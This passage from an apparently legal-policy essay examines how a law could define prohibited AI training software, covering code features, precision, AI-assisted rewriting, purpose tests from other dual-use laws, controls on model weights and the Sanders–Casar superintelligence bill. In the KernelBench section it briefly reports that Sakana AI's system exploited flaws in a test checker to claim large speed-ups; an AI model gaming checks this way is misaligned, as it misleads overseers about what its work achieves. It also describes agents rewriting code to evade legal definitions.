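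The drafter could add "in order to reduce an error". This wording excludes the cosmology simulation. It also seems to exclude PyMC's main method, which finds a spread of plausible values rather than the smallest error. But PyMC, like almost every statistics package, also includes methods that search for a single best fit. The weather analysis remains covered because it minimizes an error.

**Clause B** does not cover the weather analysis or, as long as nobody builds a network in it, PyMC. It still covers GraphCast, llm.c and any student's exercise in recognizing handwritten digits, along with the image recognition that Scher and colleagues want to leave alone. The term "neural network" also needs a definition. If it means any formula that multiplies inputs by weights and applies a simple function, logistic regression is a network with one layer. Requiring at least two layers would exclude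 logistic regression but still cover the digit exercise.

**Clause C** gives the best result of the three. It catches the Llama run and Megatron-LM but none of the five harmless programs. It also doesn't catch the hospital's fine-tuning, because a model of that size can be fine-tuned on one or a few chips with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. ESM3, the large protein model, is a transformer, so whether the clause catches it depends on how many chips its developers used.

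But the number of chips is not in the code. Megatron-LM reads it as a setting when a run starts, so the same files serve eight chips or eight thousand. A court could take the clause to mean software that *can* train across more than 1,000 chips. PyTorch would then fall under it, because it includes tools for dividing a model among many chips, and llm.c might too, because it can run on several machines. Or the court could take the clause to mean software that someone *is using* on more than 1,000 chips. That reading gives the results in the table, but it depends on the training run and makes the code irrelevant.

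The word "transformer" creates a second weakness. Mamba, a newer design, carries forward a compressed summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion weights trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The version without attention did worse than the transformer on some tasks, notably copying passages from its input. A mixed version, with attention in about 7% of its layers, averaged 2.65 points higher than the transformer on 12 standard tests. A company could therefore avoid a narrow definition of "transformer" without making its models less capable. A definition that included any use of attention would stay effective longer, but it would also cover more harmless networks.

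The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a technical body keep a list of permitted methods instead of prohibited ones, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those methods. Developers would have to submit all their training code before such a run, and inspectors would check it against the list. A new design like Mamba would be forbidden until the body approved it, so a developer could not get around the rule by inventing one. This is workable because few runs exceed the computation threshold and need inspection. Applied to all software, the same rule would prohibit every numerical method not on the list.

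### Numerical precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The 64-bit format that physicists have traditionally used holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and 16-bit formats hold about three. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 mostly in a 16-bit format, and DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits. Low precision therefore seems to distinguish AI from science, and the draft treaty would let inspectors use limits on precision to tell AI work from other work.

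Restricting software to 64-bit arithmetic could be an effective way to slow training. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a developer under this limit would train about 15 times more slowly than in 16 bits on the same chips. That slowdown would hinder the developer much more than having to rewrite a program.

It works less well as a way to identify AI, because science has been moving to lower precision too. The European weather centre switched its forecasts from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021 and spent the time saved on a more detailed picture of the atmosphere. Other fields have gone down to 16 bits with a technique called iterative refinement, which obtains an accurate answer from inaccurate arithmetic. To solve 3x = 1 on a machine that keeps only two digits:

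1. The machine gives x = 0.33.
2. An accurate check gives 3 × 0.33 = 0.99, which is 0.01 too small.
3. The machine solves 3d = 0.01 for the correction and gives d = 0.0033.
4. The corrected answer is x = 0.3333.

Another round gives 0.333333. Solving a large system of equations takes far more operations than checking the solution, so nearly all the work can run in low precision. In 2018, Haidar and colleagues reported solving such systems on Nvidia chips up to four times as fast as with 64-bit arithmetic alone, to the same accuracy. The gap has since widened. In 2025 El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard 64-bit test of solving equations, and 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on the version that allows mixed precision.

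Scientists can also build 64-bit results entirely out of small pieces. The principle is the one behind long multiplication. To find 1234 × 5678 with a device that multiplies only two-digit numbers, split each number in half:

12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652.

The Ozaki scheme multiplies matrices of 64-bit numbers on the circuits that chip makers added for AI. It cuts each number into slices of a few bits, multiplies the slices exactly, and adds up the products. In 2025 Nvidia built a version into cuBLAS, its linear algebra library. Physicists have a growing reason to use it, because Nvidia's B300 can do little more than 1 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations a second, compared with nearly 40 trillion for the earlier B200. An inspector who saw a B300 performing vast numbers of 8-bit multiplications couldn't tell from that alone whether it was running a language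 model or a chemistry simulation.

Low-precision arithmetic also fails as a marker for small AI programs. Karpathy's microgpt uses Python's ordinary 64-bit numbers, and the simplest version of llm.c uses 32-bit numbers. There is no reason for a ban to cover either program, but they show that training doesn't require low precision, even though low precision makes it more efficient.

Chips are no easier to classify than arithmetic. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they propose monitoring clusters based on total computing speed. They would also like governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because mixed sites could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing, though they do not consider this essential. Such separation would be impossible in the El Capitan supercomputer, because each of its main chips combines a general-purpose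 processor with a GPU.

### The cost of rewriting

A clause can identify software by features of its code, such as a named framework, an automatic differentiation library or a particular attention kernel, or by what the software does, such as updating weights from derivatives. Rewriting the code removes the code features without changing what the software does. A clause about function alone tends to be as broad as Clause A, so drafters have a reason to add code features. The value of those features depends on how much work a rewrite takes.

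Writing a small trainer without a framework took little work even before AI could help. The 200 lines of microgpt include their own automatic differentiation, so a ban on distributing PyTorch would not affect them. llm.c, a much faster program, took more work. Karpathy and volunteers began it in April 2024 and by July had trained the largest GPT-2 design with it. By Karpathy's measurements, it ran about 7% faster than PyTorch. A handful of skilled people thus replaced the framework in about three months without losing speed, though only for one family of models.

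AI systems are now taking over this kind of work. KernelBench, a test that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well language models write GPU kernels. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. In each task, the model receives a PyTorch program and must write replacement code. A checker runs and times both programs on random inputs and compares their outputs. In early 2025, the best models produced correct code at least as fast as PyTorch's in fewer than 20% of tasks. A year later, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its CUDA Agent, a model trained specifically to write kernels, beat PyTorch's automatic speed-up tool on all the single operations and sequences and on 92% of the complete networks.

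These scores need some caution, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the checker. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI had to retract claims of very large speed-ups after outsiders found that its system had done this. The tasks are also short, and each comes with a program that already works. But someone who wants to rewrite forbidden training code also has a working program, and can use its output as the right answer to every test.

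Whole frameworks are longer, and AI-written ones have so far been rougher. *VibeTensor* (2026), by Xu and colleagues at Nvidia, describes a deep learning framework that AI agents wrote under general human direction. People set the goals but did not review each change, relying instead on tests that the agents ran, including comparisons with PyTorch. The framework has its own arrays, reverse-mode automatic differentiation and GPU memory management. It successfully trained three small models, including a miniature GPT, but took roughly two to six times as long as PyTorch. The researchers attributed the slowdown partly to poor interaction between components that worked well separately.

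Agents have also produced large programs outside machine learning. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of the company's Claude model had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, although the programs it compiled ran slowly. The same year, the developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had agents port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Such a port keeps a program's behaviour while changing almost every line of its text.

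If evading a definition should take specialists a year or make training ten times slower, definitions based on features of the program's text now offer little protection for software that runs on one machine. Software for thousands of chips is harder to replace. VibeTensor's support for several chips was experimental, and no published test shows agents replacing Megatron-LM at full scale. Much of the difficulty at that scale lies outside the code. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's engineers dealt with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. A newly written library would have to handle the same kinds of faults to finish a run.

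That obstacle would stop a hobbyist or a small company. It would hinder the companies a ban is mainly meant to stop the least, because they already employ the engineers who keep such runs going and have the most capable agents to help rewrite the code.

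## Defining prohibited software by its purpose

A definition based on what software is for would still cover Megatron-LM if a company had its AI agents rewrite every line, because the result would still be a library for training large language models. But a physicist and a frontier AI lab can run the same file for different reasons, so a court has to infer purpose from what people wrote, said and did.

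### Three tests of purpose

Laws on dual-use tools, which have both lawful and unlawful uses, rely on three tests. In a case about lock picks, a court applying a design-purpose test looks at why the manufacturer made them. Under a knowledge test, it looks at whether the shop that sold them knew the customer was a burglar. Under a lawful-use test, it looks at whether locksmiths and people locked out of their homes make substantial use of such picks, regardless of what the manufacturer intended or the shop knew.

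The results can also change at different times. A maker's reasons for developing a product are settled once it is finished, while a supplier's knowledge varies from one customer to the next. Lawful uses can grow for years after release, as they did when physicists and chemists started using software written for neural networks.

### "Specially designed" in the US export rules

US export law contains an unusually detailed design-purpose test. Many entries in its control list, including the lapsed one for geospatial imagery software, apply only to items "specially designed" for some function. Paragraph (a) of the definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, sets out which items count as specially designed, and paragraph (b) exempts some of them. Congress could borrow this definition for a ban, for example in a clause on "software specially designed for training models with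 more than 10²⁴ FLOP".

Paragraph (a) covers an item in either of two ways. Under (a)(1), it covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. This applies to software because the rules define "item" to include goods, software and know-how. The bureau gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded electrical signal, as does a device for setting off explosives. The rule does not cover the opener because it has a short range and simple coding, and so lacks the properties that make a detonating device work.

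Under (a)(2), the item is a part, an accessory or software "for use in or with" a listed commodity. The rules exclude software from the meaning of "commodity", so (a)(2) covers programs that run on a listed machine but not programs that only work with other programs. The control list has included Nvidia's H100 since 2022, so a clause that borrowed the whole definition could, if read literally, cover cuBLAS because it runs on that chip.

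Paragraph (b) has six conditions, and meeting any one of them releases the item.

| Condition | What releases the item | Does it apply to software? |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Officials have formally placed it under an entry that does not use "specially designed", or found that no entry covers it | Yes |
| (b)(2) | It is a screw, washer, spring or similar small part | No |
| (b)(3) | It matches something already used in a product that is in production and has few or no controls | Yes; the match must include the design, logic flow and algorithms |
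| (b)(4) | Its makers knew that people would use it with controlled products and also with products that have few or no controls | Yes, with documents |
| (b)(5) | Its makers developed it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind | Yes, with documents |
| (b)(6) | Its makers developed it for products that have few or no controls | Yes, with documents |

For the last three conditions, the maker needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. An explanation written after an investigation begins doesn't count. Open-source projects may find this easier than companies do, because they often keep a dated public record of their design discussions, but a student who wrote a trainer over a weekend may have no record.

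The general-purpose condition, (b)(5), is hard for a framework to meet because the rules define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. PyTorch's developers plainly knew that people would train neural networks with it. They could more easily rely on (b)(4), the condition for mixed use. Since 2017, the project's public description has listed its usual uses as deep learning research and replacing NumPy (Python's standard package for array arithmetic) to get the speed of a GPU.

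The bureau wrote these conditions mainly for parts that go into products, so a drafter would have to adapt them to training. A mixed-use condition would then release any software whose makers expected people to use it for both permitted and prohibited runs. That might include even Megatron-LM. The largest language model in the first Megatron-LM paper, from 2019, had 8.3 billion weights and took around 10²² FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the limit. Prohibited training is mostly a larger version of permitted training, so almost every tool for one is also a tool for the other. The clause might cover PyTorch without the mixed-use condition, but adding the condition might leave it covering almost nothing.

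### The exclusion for published software

Published code, including PyTorch, is exempt even if it meets the definition. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, software counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. *The EAR and Open Source Software*, the Linux Foundation's guide for developers, says the rules therefore exempt most open-source software.

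According to Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), when the bureau extended the exclusion to some encryption programs, it explained that removing them from the rules would not affect export policy because anyone could already download them. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that governments cannot subject open-source models to export controls because anyone can get them.

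Yet the exclusion has exceptions. Encryption source code can remain subject to the rules after publication, and so can files for making a gun if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The firearm exception covers files that a machine can use directly, but not general design software. A ban on AI training could similarly forbid publishing a complete training script, with all settings chosen, for a model above the limit. That would leave PyTorch available, but a competent programmer could write the missing script.

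Such a rule could also face constitutional objections in the United States. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

### When attackers and defenders need the same tool

A design-purpose test works poorly when lawful and unlawful users need the same design. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports related to "intrusion software", because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The definition, which the Bureau of Industry and Security still uses, covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program run outside instructions. The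 control applied to products specially designed to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and to the know-how for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that their work depended on both. A researcher who reports a flaw to a software company often proves it by sending a short program that exploits it. That program defeats protections and runs outside instructions, just as spyware does. When the US government published a draft rule in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of export licences. The government went back to the other member states, and in 2017 they agreed to exempt know-how that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed "operate" to "command and control". The United States adopted its version in October 2021, with a further exception for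 much legitimate security work.

During those eight years the states kept the core definition and mainly changed which activities it affected. A better description of the software would not have separated attackers from defenders. The same difficulty applies to AI, because a university training a small language model and a company training a prohibited one want software with the same design.

Criminal law must settle such cases under a stricter standard of clarity. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires states to punish people who make, sell or obtain hacking tools. Its drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool, because guilt would then depend on intent alone. They settled on programs "designed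 or adapted primarily" for committing an offence, and added that the accused must intend such a use. Authorized testing is exempt. Stuckenberg, a criminal-law scholar who advised the German parliament, argued that suitability for crime could not be enough to prohibit a program, because even harmless everyday programs can be used to commit crimes.

Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, took effect in 2007 without the word "primarily". It punishes preparing certain computer crimes with programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and has been two years since 2015. The government first said that a program could qualify even if crime was only one of its objective purposes. It later assured the upper house of parliament that the section did not cover dual-use tools. Schuster (2008) pointed out that the legislative record contradicted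 itself on what a program's purpose was.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, declined to take up complaints against the section. One complainant managed a firm that tested clients' networks by simulating attacks. Another, a professor in Berlin, gave his students programs such as nmap, which scans computers for openings, and had heard that a few of them misused the programs. The court found that the section did not threaten this kind of work, because it covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing the listed crimes, and only if that intention shows objectively. Covering programs because they are suitable for those crimes, even specifically suitable, would in the court's view violate the constitutional rule that criminal laws must be definite. The firm could even obtain real malware from dubious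 internet forums, as long as it used the malware to test systems with their owners' consent.

According to slides from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the court found that most of the programs in the complaints fell outside the section and that, for the rest, the complainants lacked the necessary intent. The decision protected makers of dual-use tools, but they had waited almost two years for it. In January 2013, a proposed amendment to an inquiry report in the Bundestag (2013), Germany's parliament, still mentioned uncertainty at security firms and universities.

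US copyright law gives toolmakers less protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans trafficking in tools for getting around copy protection. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its makers designed it primarily to get around the protection.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- Someone markets it for that use.

Under the Budapest Convention, by contrast, prosecutors must prove both the design and the intent.

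In 2000 a federal court applied the act to DeCSS, a short program that unlocks DVDs. Its defenders said that programmers had written it to play the discs on Linux computers. The judge considered this motive immaterial because the program still unlocked the discs. In 2004 another court ruled against 321 Studios, a company that sold DVD-copying software, even though customers could use the copies lawfully. Both judges could identify the forbidden purpose from a specific operation in the code. Training software has no such operation, because the same code trains both prohibited and permitted models.

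### Lawful uses and the supplier's knowledge

Patent law has long dealt with products that work the same way whether their use is lawful or not. If a photocopying process is patented, a company that sells a part made especially for using the process without permission can be liable for its customers' infringement. A company that sells ordinary paper is not liable, because paper is a "staple article of commerce", a product suitable for substantial lawful use.

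In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court brought this rule into copyright law. Film studios had sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy films unlawfully. But many people recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful. By five votes to four, it held that Sony was not liable, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. The test favours toolmakers because the lawful uses need not outnumber the unlawful ones.

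The justices have not agreed on how many lawful uses are enough. *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software, and nearly 90% of the files available on one of its networks were copyrighted. Three justices doubted that the software had substantial lawful uses. Three others thought that the remaining 10% sufficed, since the share of plainly authorized recordings in the Sony case had been about as small. The Court avoided the question and decided the case on the companies' conduct. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had shut down. They had built no filters, and their earnings rose with use of the software. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes this conduct as inducement, meaning active steps to encourage infringement.

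In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* that knowledge of infringement alone does not make a service provider liable for it. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about subscribers' accounts over roughly two years, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court reversed the judgment, holding that a provider is liable only if it induced infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to limiting liability to those two grounds. She argued that intent can sometimes follow from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will use it to shoot someone.

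These cases concern copyright law, so they would not prevent Congress from writing a stricter rule for AI. The Court noted that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to hold one person liable for another's acts. But the cases show how much a lawful-use test protects general tools, and how a supplier can lose that protection through its own conduct.

### Purpose combined with quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has to cover dual-use chemicals, which can serve as weapons but also have large-scale industrial uses. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now make plastics from it. The treaty therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule, known as the general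 purpose criterion, also covers chemicals invented after the treaty, so chemists cannot escape it by altering a molecule.

The limit on types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A plastics factory can explain a large stock of phosgene by pointing to its production, but a company with no such production would struggle to explain the same stock, whatever it said about its intentions. The treaty also lists particularly dangerous chemicals, which governments must declare and open to inspection.

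The criterion has proved too broad as a criminal law. The US statute implementing the treaty used nearly the same definition, and prosecutors charged a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the statute, partly because the prosecutors' reading would have classified common household products as chemical weapons.

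The number of copies of a program someone holds is not useful evidence of a prohibited purpose, because a person can easily make a thousand copies of PyTorch, and one is enough to train a prohibited model. Quantities matter only for the chips, data and operations used in a training run.

### The tests applied to four tools

Whether a purpose-based definition covers a piece of AI software depends on which purpose the law forbids. A law might ban software for training any neural network, or only software for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. The table gives the results for four tools.

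| | Made mainly to train neural networks? | Made mainly for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP? | Does its supplier know that such runs use it? | Does it have substantial lawful uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Triton | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Megatron-LM | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes, while smaller runs stay legal |

PyTorch's developers called it a "deep learning library" in the title of their 2019 paper. It fails the design-purpose test if the forbidden purpose is training neural networks, and later use by scientists does not change why its makers created it. It passes if the forbidden purpose is training above the limit, because most people who use it will never come near that limit. The same results apply to Triton, which its introductory paper described as a language for "neural network computations".

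A design-purpose test could also treat two similar frameworks differently. JAX's developers describe it as a tool for both numerical computing and large-scale machine learning. Its core does much the same work as PyTorch's, but its developers could more easily show that they designed it for science. Developers could then protect themselves by wording their project pages carefully.

The knowledge test covers all four tools if general awareness is enough. Nvidia knows that frontier labs use cuBLAS, and anyone who maintains a popular linear algebra library could guess that labs use it. No one could then safely publish code for fast matrix multiplication. If the supplier must instead know about a particular forbidden run, publication is safe, because the publisher rarely knows who downloads the code. The test would still cover an engineer who adapts Megatron-LM for a customer after learning that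 the customer plans an illegal run. Few suppliers would fit that description, but a prohibited run might need their help.

All four tools have substantial lawful uses, so the lawful-use test alone would not prohibit any of them. Scientific uses are enough to exempt cuBLAS and PyTorch. The status of Triton and Megatron-LM depends more on which neural networks remain legal. Megatron-LM could still be used lawfully for the monitored runs that the draft treaty permits. A ban on all large language models would eliminate most of its lawful uses, but Triton could still be used for smaller models and other kinds of network.

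A design-purpose test aimed at runs above 10²⁴ FLOP works well on the other test programs. It permits the weather analysis, PyMC, the cosmology simulation and GraphCast, whose makers had other aims, and llm.c, which Karpathy wrote largely to teach. It prohibits the scripts and settings that Meta's engineers prepared for the Llama run, but not the PyTorch code they run on. It also permits the hospital's fine-tuning, a disputed case, because that job is far below the limit.

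### Proving purpose

These results assume that a court can find out what a maker intended, but developers can easily disclaim a purpose. A company could rename a library like Megatron-LM "a toolkit for distributed matrix calculations" and delete every mention of language models from the manual. Courts also tend to examine purpose only after someone has acted, so a conviction for illegal training may come when the model already exists and others have copied its weights. Programmers deciding whether to publish a tool cannot be sure how a jury will later interpret their messages.

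Courts routinely decide such questions. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for selling drug paraphernalia, which federal law defines as equipment "primarily intended or designed" for use with illegal drugs. The statute lists evidence for judges to consider, including instructions, advertising, how a shop displays its goods, and the extent of lawful uses. The Court interpreted "primarily intended" to refer to customers' probable use of the goods, so a seller could not escape liability merely by claiming a different intention. It required proof that the seller knew of that probable use, and it rejected the argument that the law was too vague. A statute on AI software could include a similar list of evidence.

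Advance rulings could reduce the uncertainty. Under the export rules, a company can ask officials to classify a product before it ships, and condition (b)(1) makes some of those decisions binding on whether the product is specially designed. A ban could similarly let developers request a ruling before they publish.

But the paraphernalia seller and the file-sharing companies needed customers, and their marketing provided evidence of their purpose. An AI company that writes training software for its own use has no reason to advertise it, so prosecutors would depend on internal messages, budgets and plans. A training run that costs tens of millions of dollars usually produces many such records, so prosecutors could often prove what the people who ordered it intended.

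Courts would have much more trouble determining the purpose of a general tool. Thousands of people have contributed to PyTorch, some to train language models and others to simulate molecules or fix a bug. The project has belonged to a foundation with several member companies since 2022. A court could examine each contributor's intentions but would have no obvious way to combine them into a single purpose for the whole framework.

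Purpose is easiest to prove once people have committed resources to it. A company that has reserved 16,000 GPUs for three months and prepared 15 trillion tokens of text cannot plausibly claim that it is doing a small numerical task, such as calibrating a photometer. Inspectors could find the reservation and the data before training starts, and this evidence would not depend on which library the company used.

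## Defining the trained model instead of the code

A law could leave PyTorch and every other tool unregulated and control only the weights that training produces. The drafter would then have to define the forbidden weights, either by the computation used to train them or by what the model can do.

### From the tools to their product

A familiar argument from export control supports this approach. Anyone can download the main training libraries, so a licence requirement would not keep them from a rival. The chips are generic too, because the same GPU can train a chatbot or simulate a molecule. A developer's data and trained models are harder for a rival to obtain, so governments should control those.

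For data, the argument is strongest where examples are scarce, as with labelled sonar recordings of submarines. It is weaker for language models because they learn largely from public web pages. A trained model is scarce regardless of its data, because anyone reproducing it has to pay for the computation again.

In January 2025 the US government adopted part of this argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export the weights of the largest models, but not training code. The bureau reasoned that a model's design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than weights are to train. Without trained weights, the code produces meaningless output. But the same rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, as the bureau did not accept that chips were too generic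 to control.

### The US control on model weights

The new entry in the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It defined parameters as any values learned during training. That definition alone could include the slope of a fitted line, so the entry relied mainly on the compute threshold to separate frontier models from everything else.

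The bureau used computation as a stand-in for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Officials would normally refuse a licence to export a model outside a list of 18 partner countries, since a single stolen copy could be duplicated and spread widely. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet.

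Published weights were exempt, however large the model. The bureau knew of no published model above the limit at the time. It judged that, for now, the benefits to small companies and research groups outweighed the risks.

A model built from a published one also stayed exempt unless the further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose a published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a company trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. The result is exempt, even though the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the main limit. The hospital that fine-tunes gpt-oss-120B could repeat its job about 80 million times before it needed a licence. The rule's preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵, probably by mistake, since the higher figure is exactly a quarter of the main limit.

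The entry also exempted unpublished models that were no better than published ones. Officials would estimate how many operations a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most capable published model on common benchmarks. Any model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the limit for unpublished models would in effect rise to that number.

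This makes sense in an export rule, because nobody gains by stealing a model weaker than a free one. But it would defeat the purpose of a ban, because the first company to publish a dangerous model would make equally large models legal for all its competitors.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of friendly countries into tiers. It did not claim that the definition of a controlled model was unworkable, but nobody had yet tried to enforce that definition. The department promised a replacement, and the guidance it published the same day was about chips.

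Other proposals still use this number. According to a summary on CongressDocket, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) combines a temporary pause at 10²⁵ operations with a permanent ban based on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar published a summary on 3 September 2026, then changed their description of the banned systems in the release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reposted.

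| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative ground | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

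Even on 3 September, the sponsors were inconsistent about the first line. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass" human intelligence, while the summary also included systems that only match it.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI about as capable as people. Another Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, defines AGI with the words "match or exceed human intelligence." If Brockman was right, the early wording might have banned Astra.

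The bill also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. None of these depends on the system's size. Bluffing is a form of deception, and Pluribus, a 2019 poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, bluffs well enough to beat professionals. Its developers trained it in eight days on a single 64-core server. The self-modification criterion, if read broadly, could cover any program that adjusts its own settings while it runs. A statute would need to define deception and self-modification more narrowly to avoid banning harmless software.

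Under the bill, developers would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that break or try to evade the law could face a "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), this means the company must dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

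Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes two industry employees who support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

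Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders agrees that cooperation with China is necessary and compares it to the nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump wants to encourage the technology.

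These arguments concern whether to stop, not how a court would recognize what the law forbids. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents. This makes the terms more confusing, because a statute that banned superintelligence without defining it could then appear to ban ordinary software such as a spellchecker.

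### Ability to destroy humanity

Article II of MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence by a single ability. The term covers any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The treaty is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a similar ability as one of two alternative criteria, but its threshold is lower because being able to overthrow the federal government is enough.

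This definition closely matches what the drafters fear and would spare every scientific program. But no laboratory can test for it safely, and whether a model meets it depends on more than the model's weights. A model that could cause a lethal pandemic this year might no longer be able to after governments stockpile vaccines, even if its weights are unchanged.

The treaty's drafters avoid the problem by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorization and in breach of the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors then need to prove only the breach. A US criminal statute could not safely copy this presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court found a due process violation because a judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Congress could avoid the difficulty by making the unauthorized training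 run itself an offence. The definition of superintelligence would then serve mainly to explain the law's purpose.

### Whether developers can know a model's abilities in advance

Developers can predict some results of training quite well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Other abilities surprised the company. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

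Arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model's chance of success is the same at each step:

0.70¹⁰ = 0.03

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

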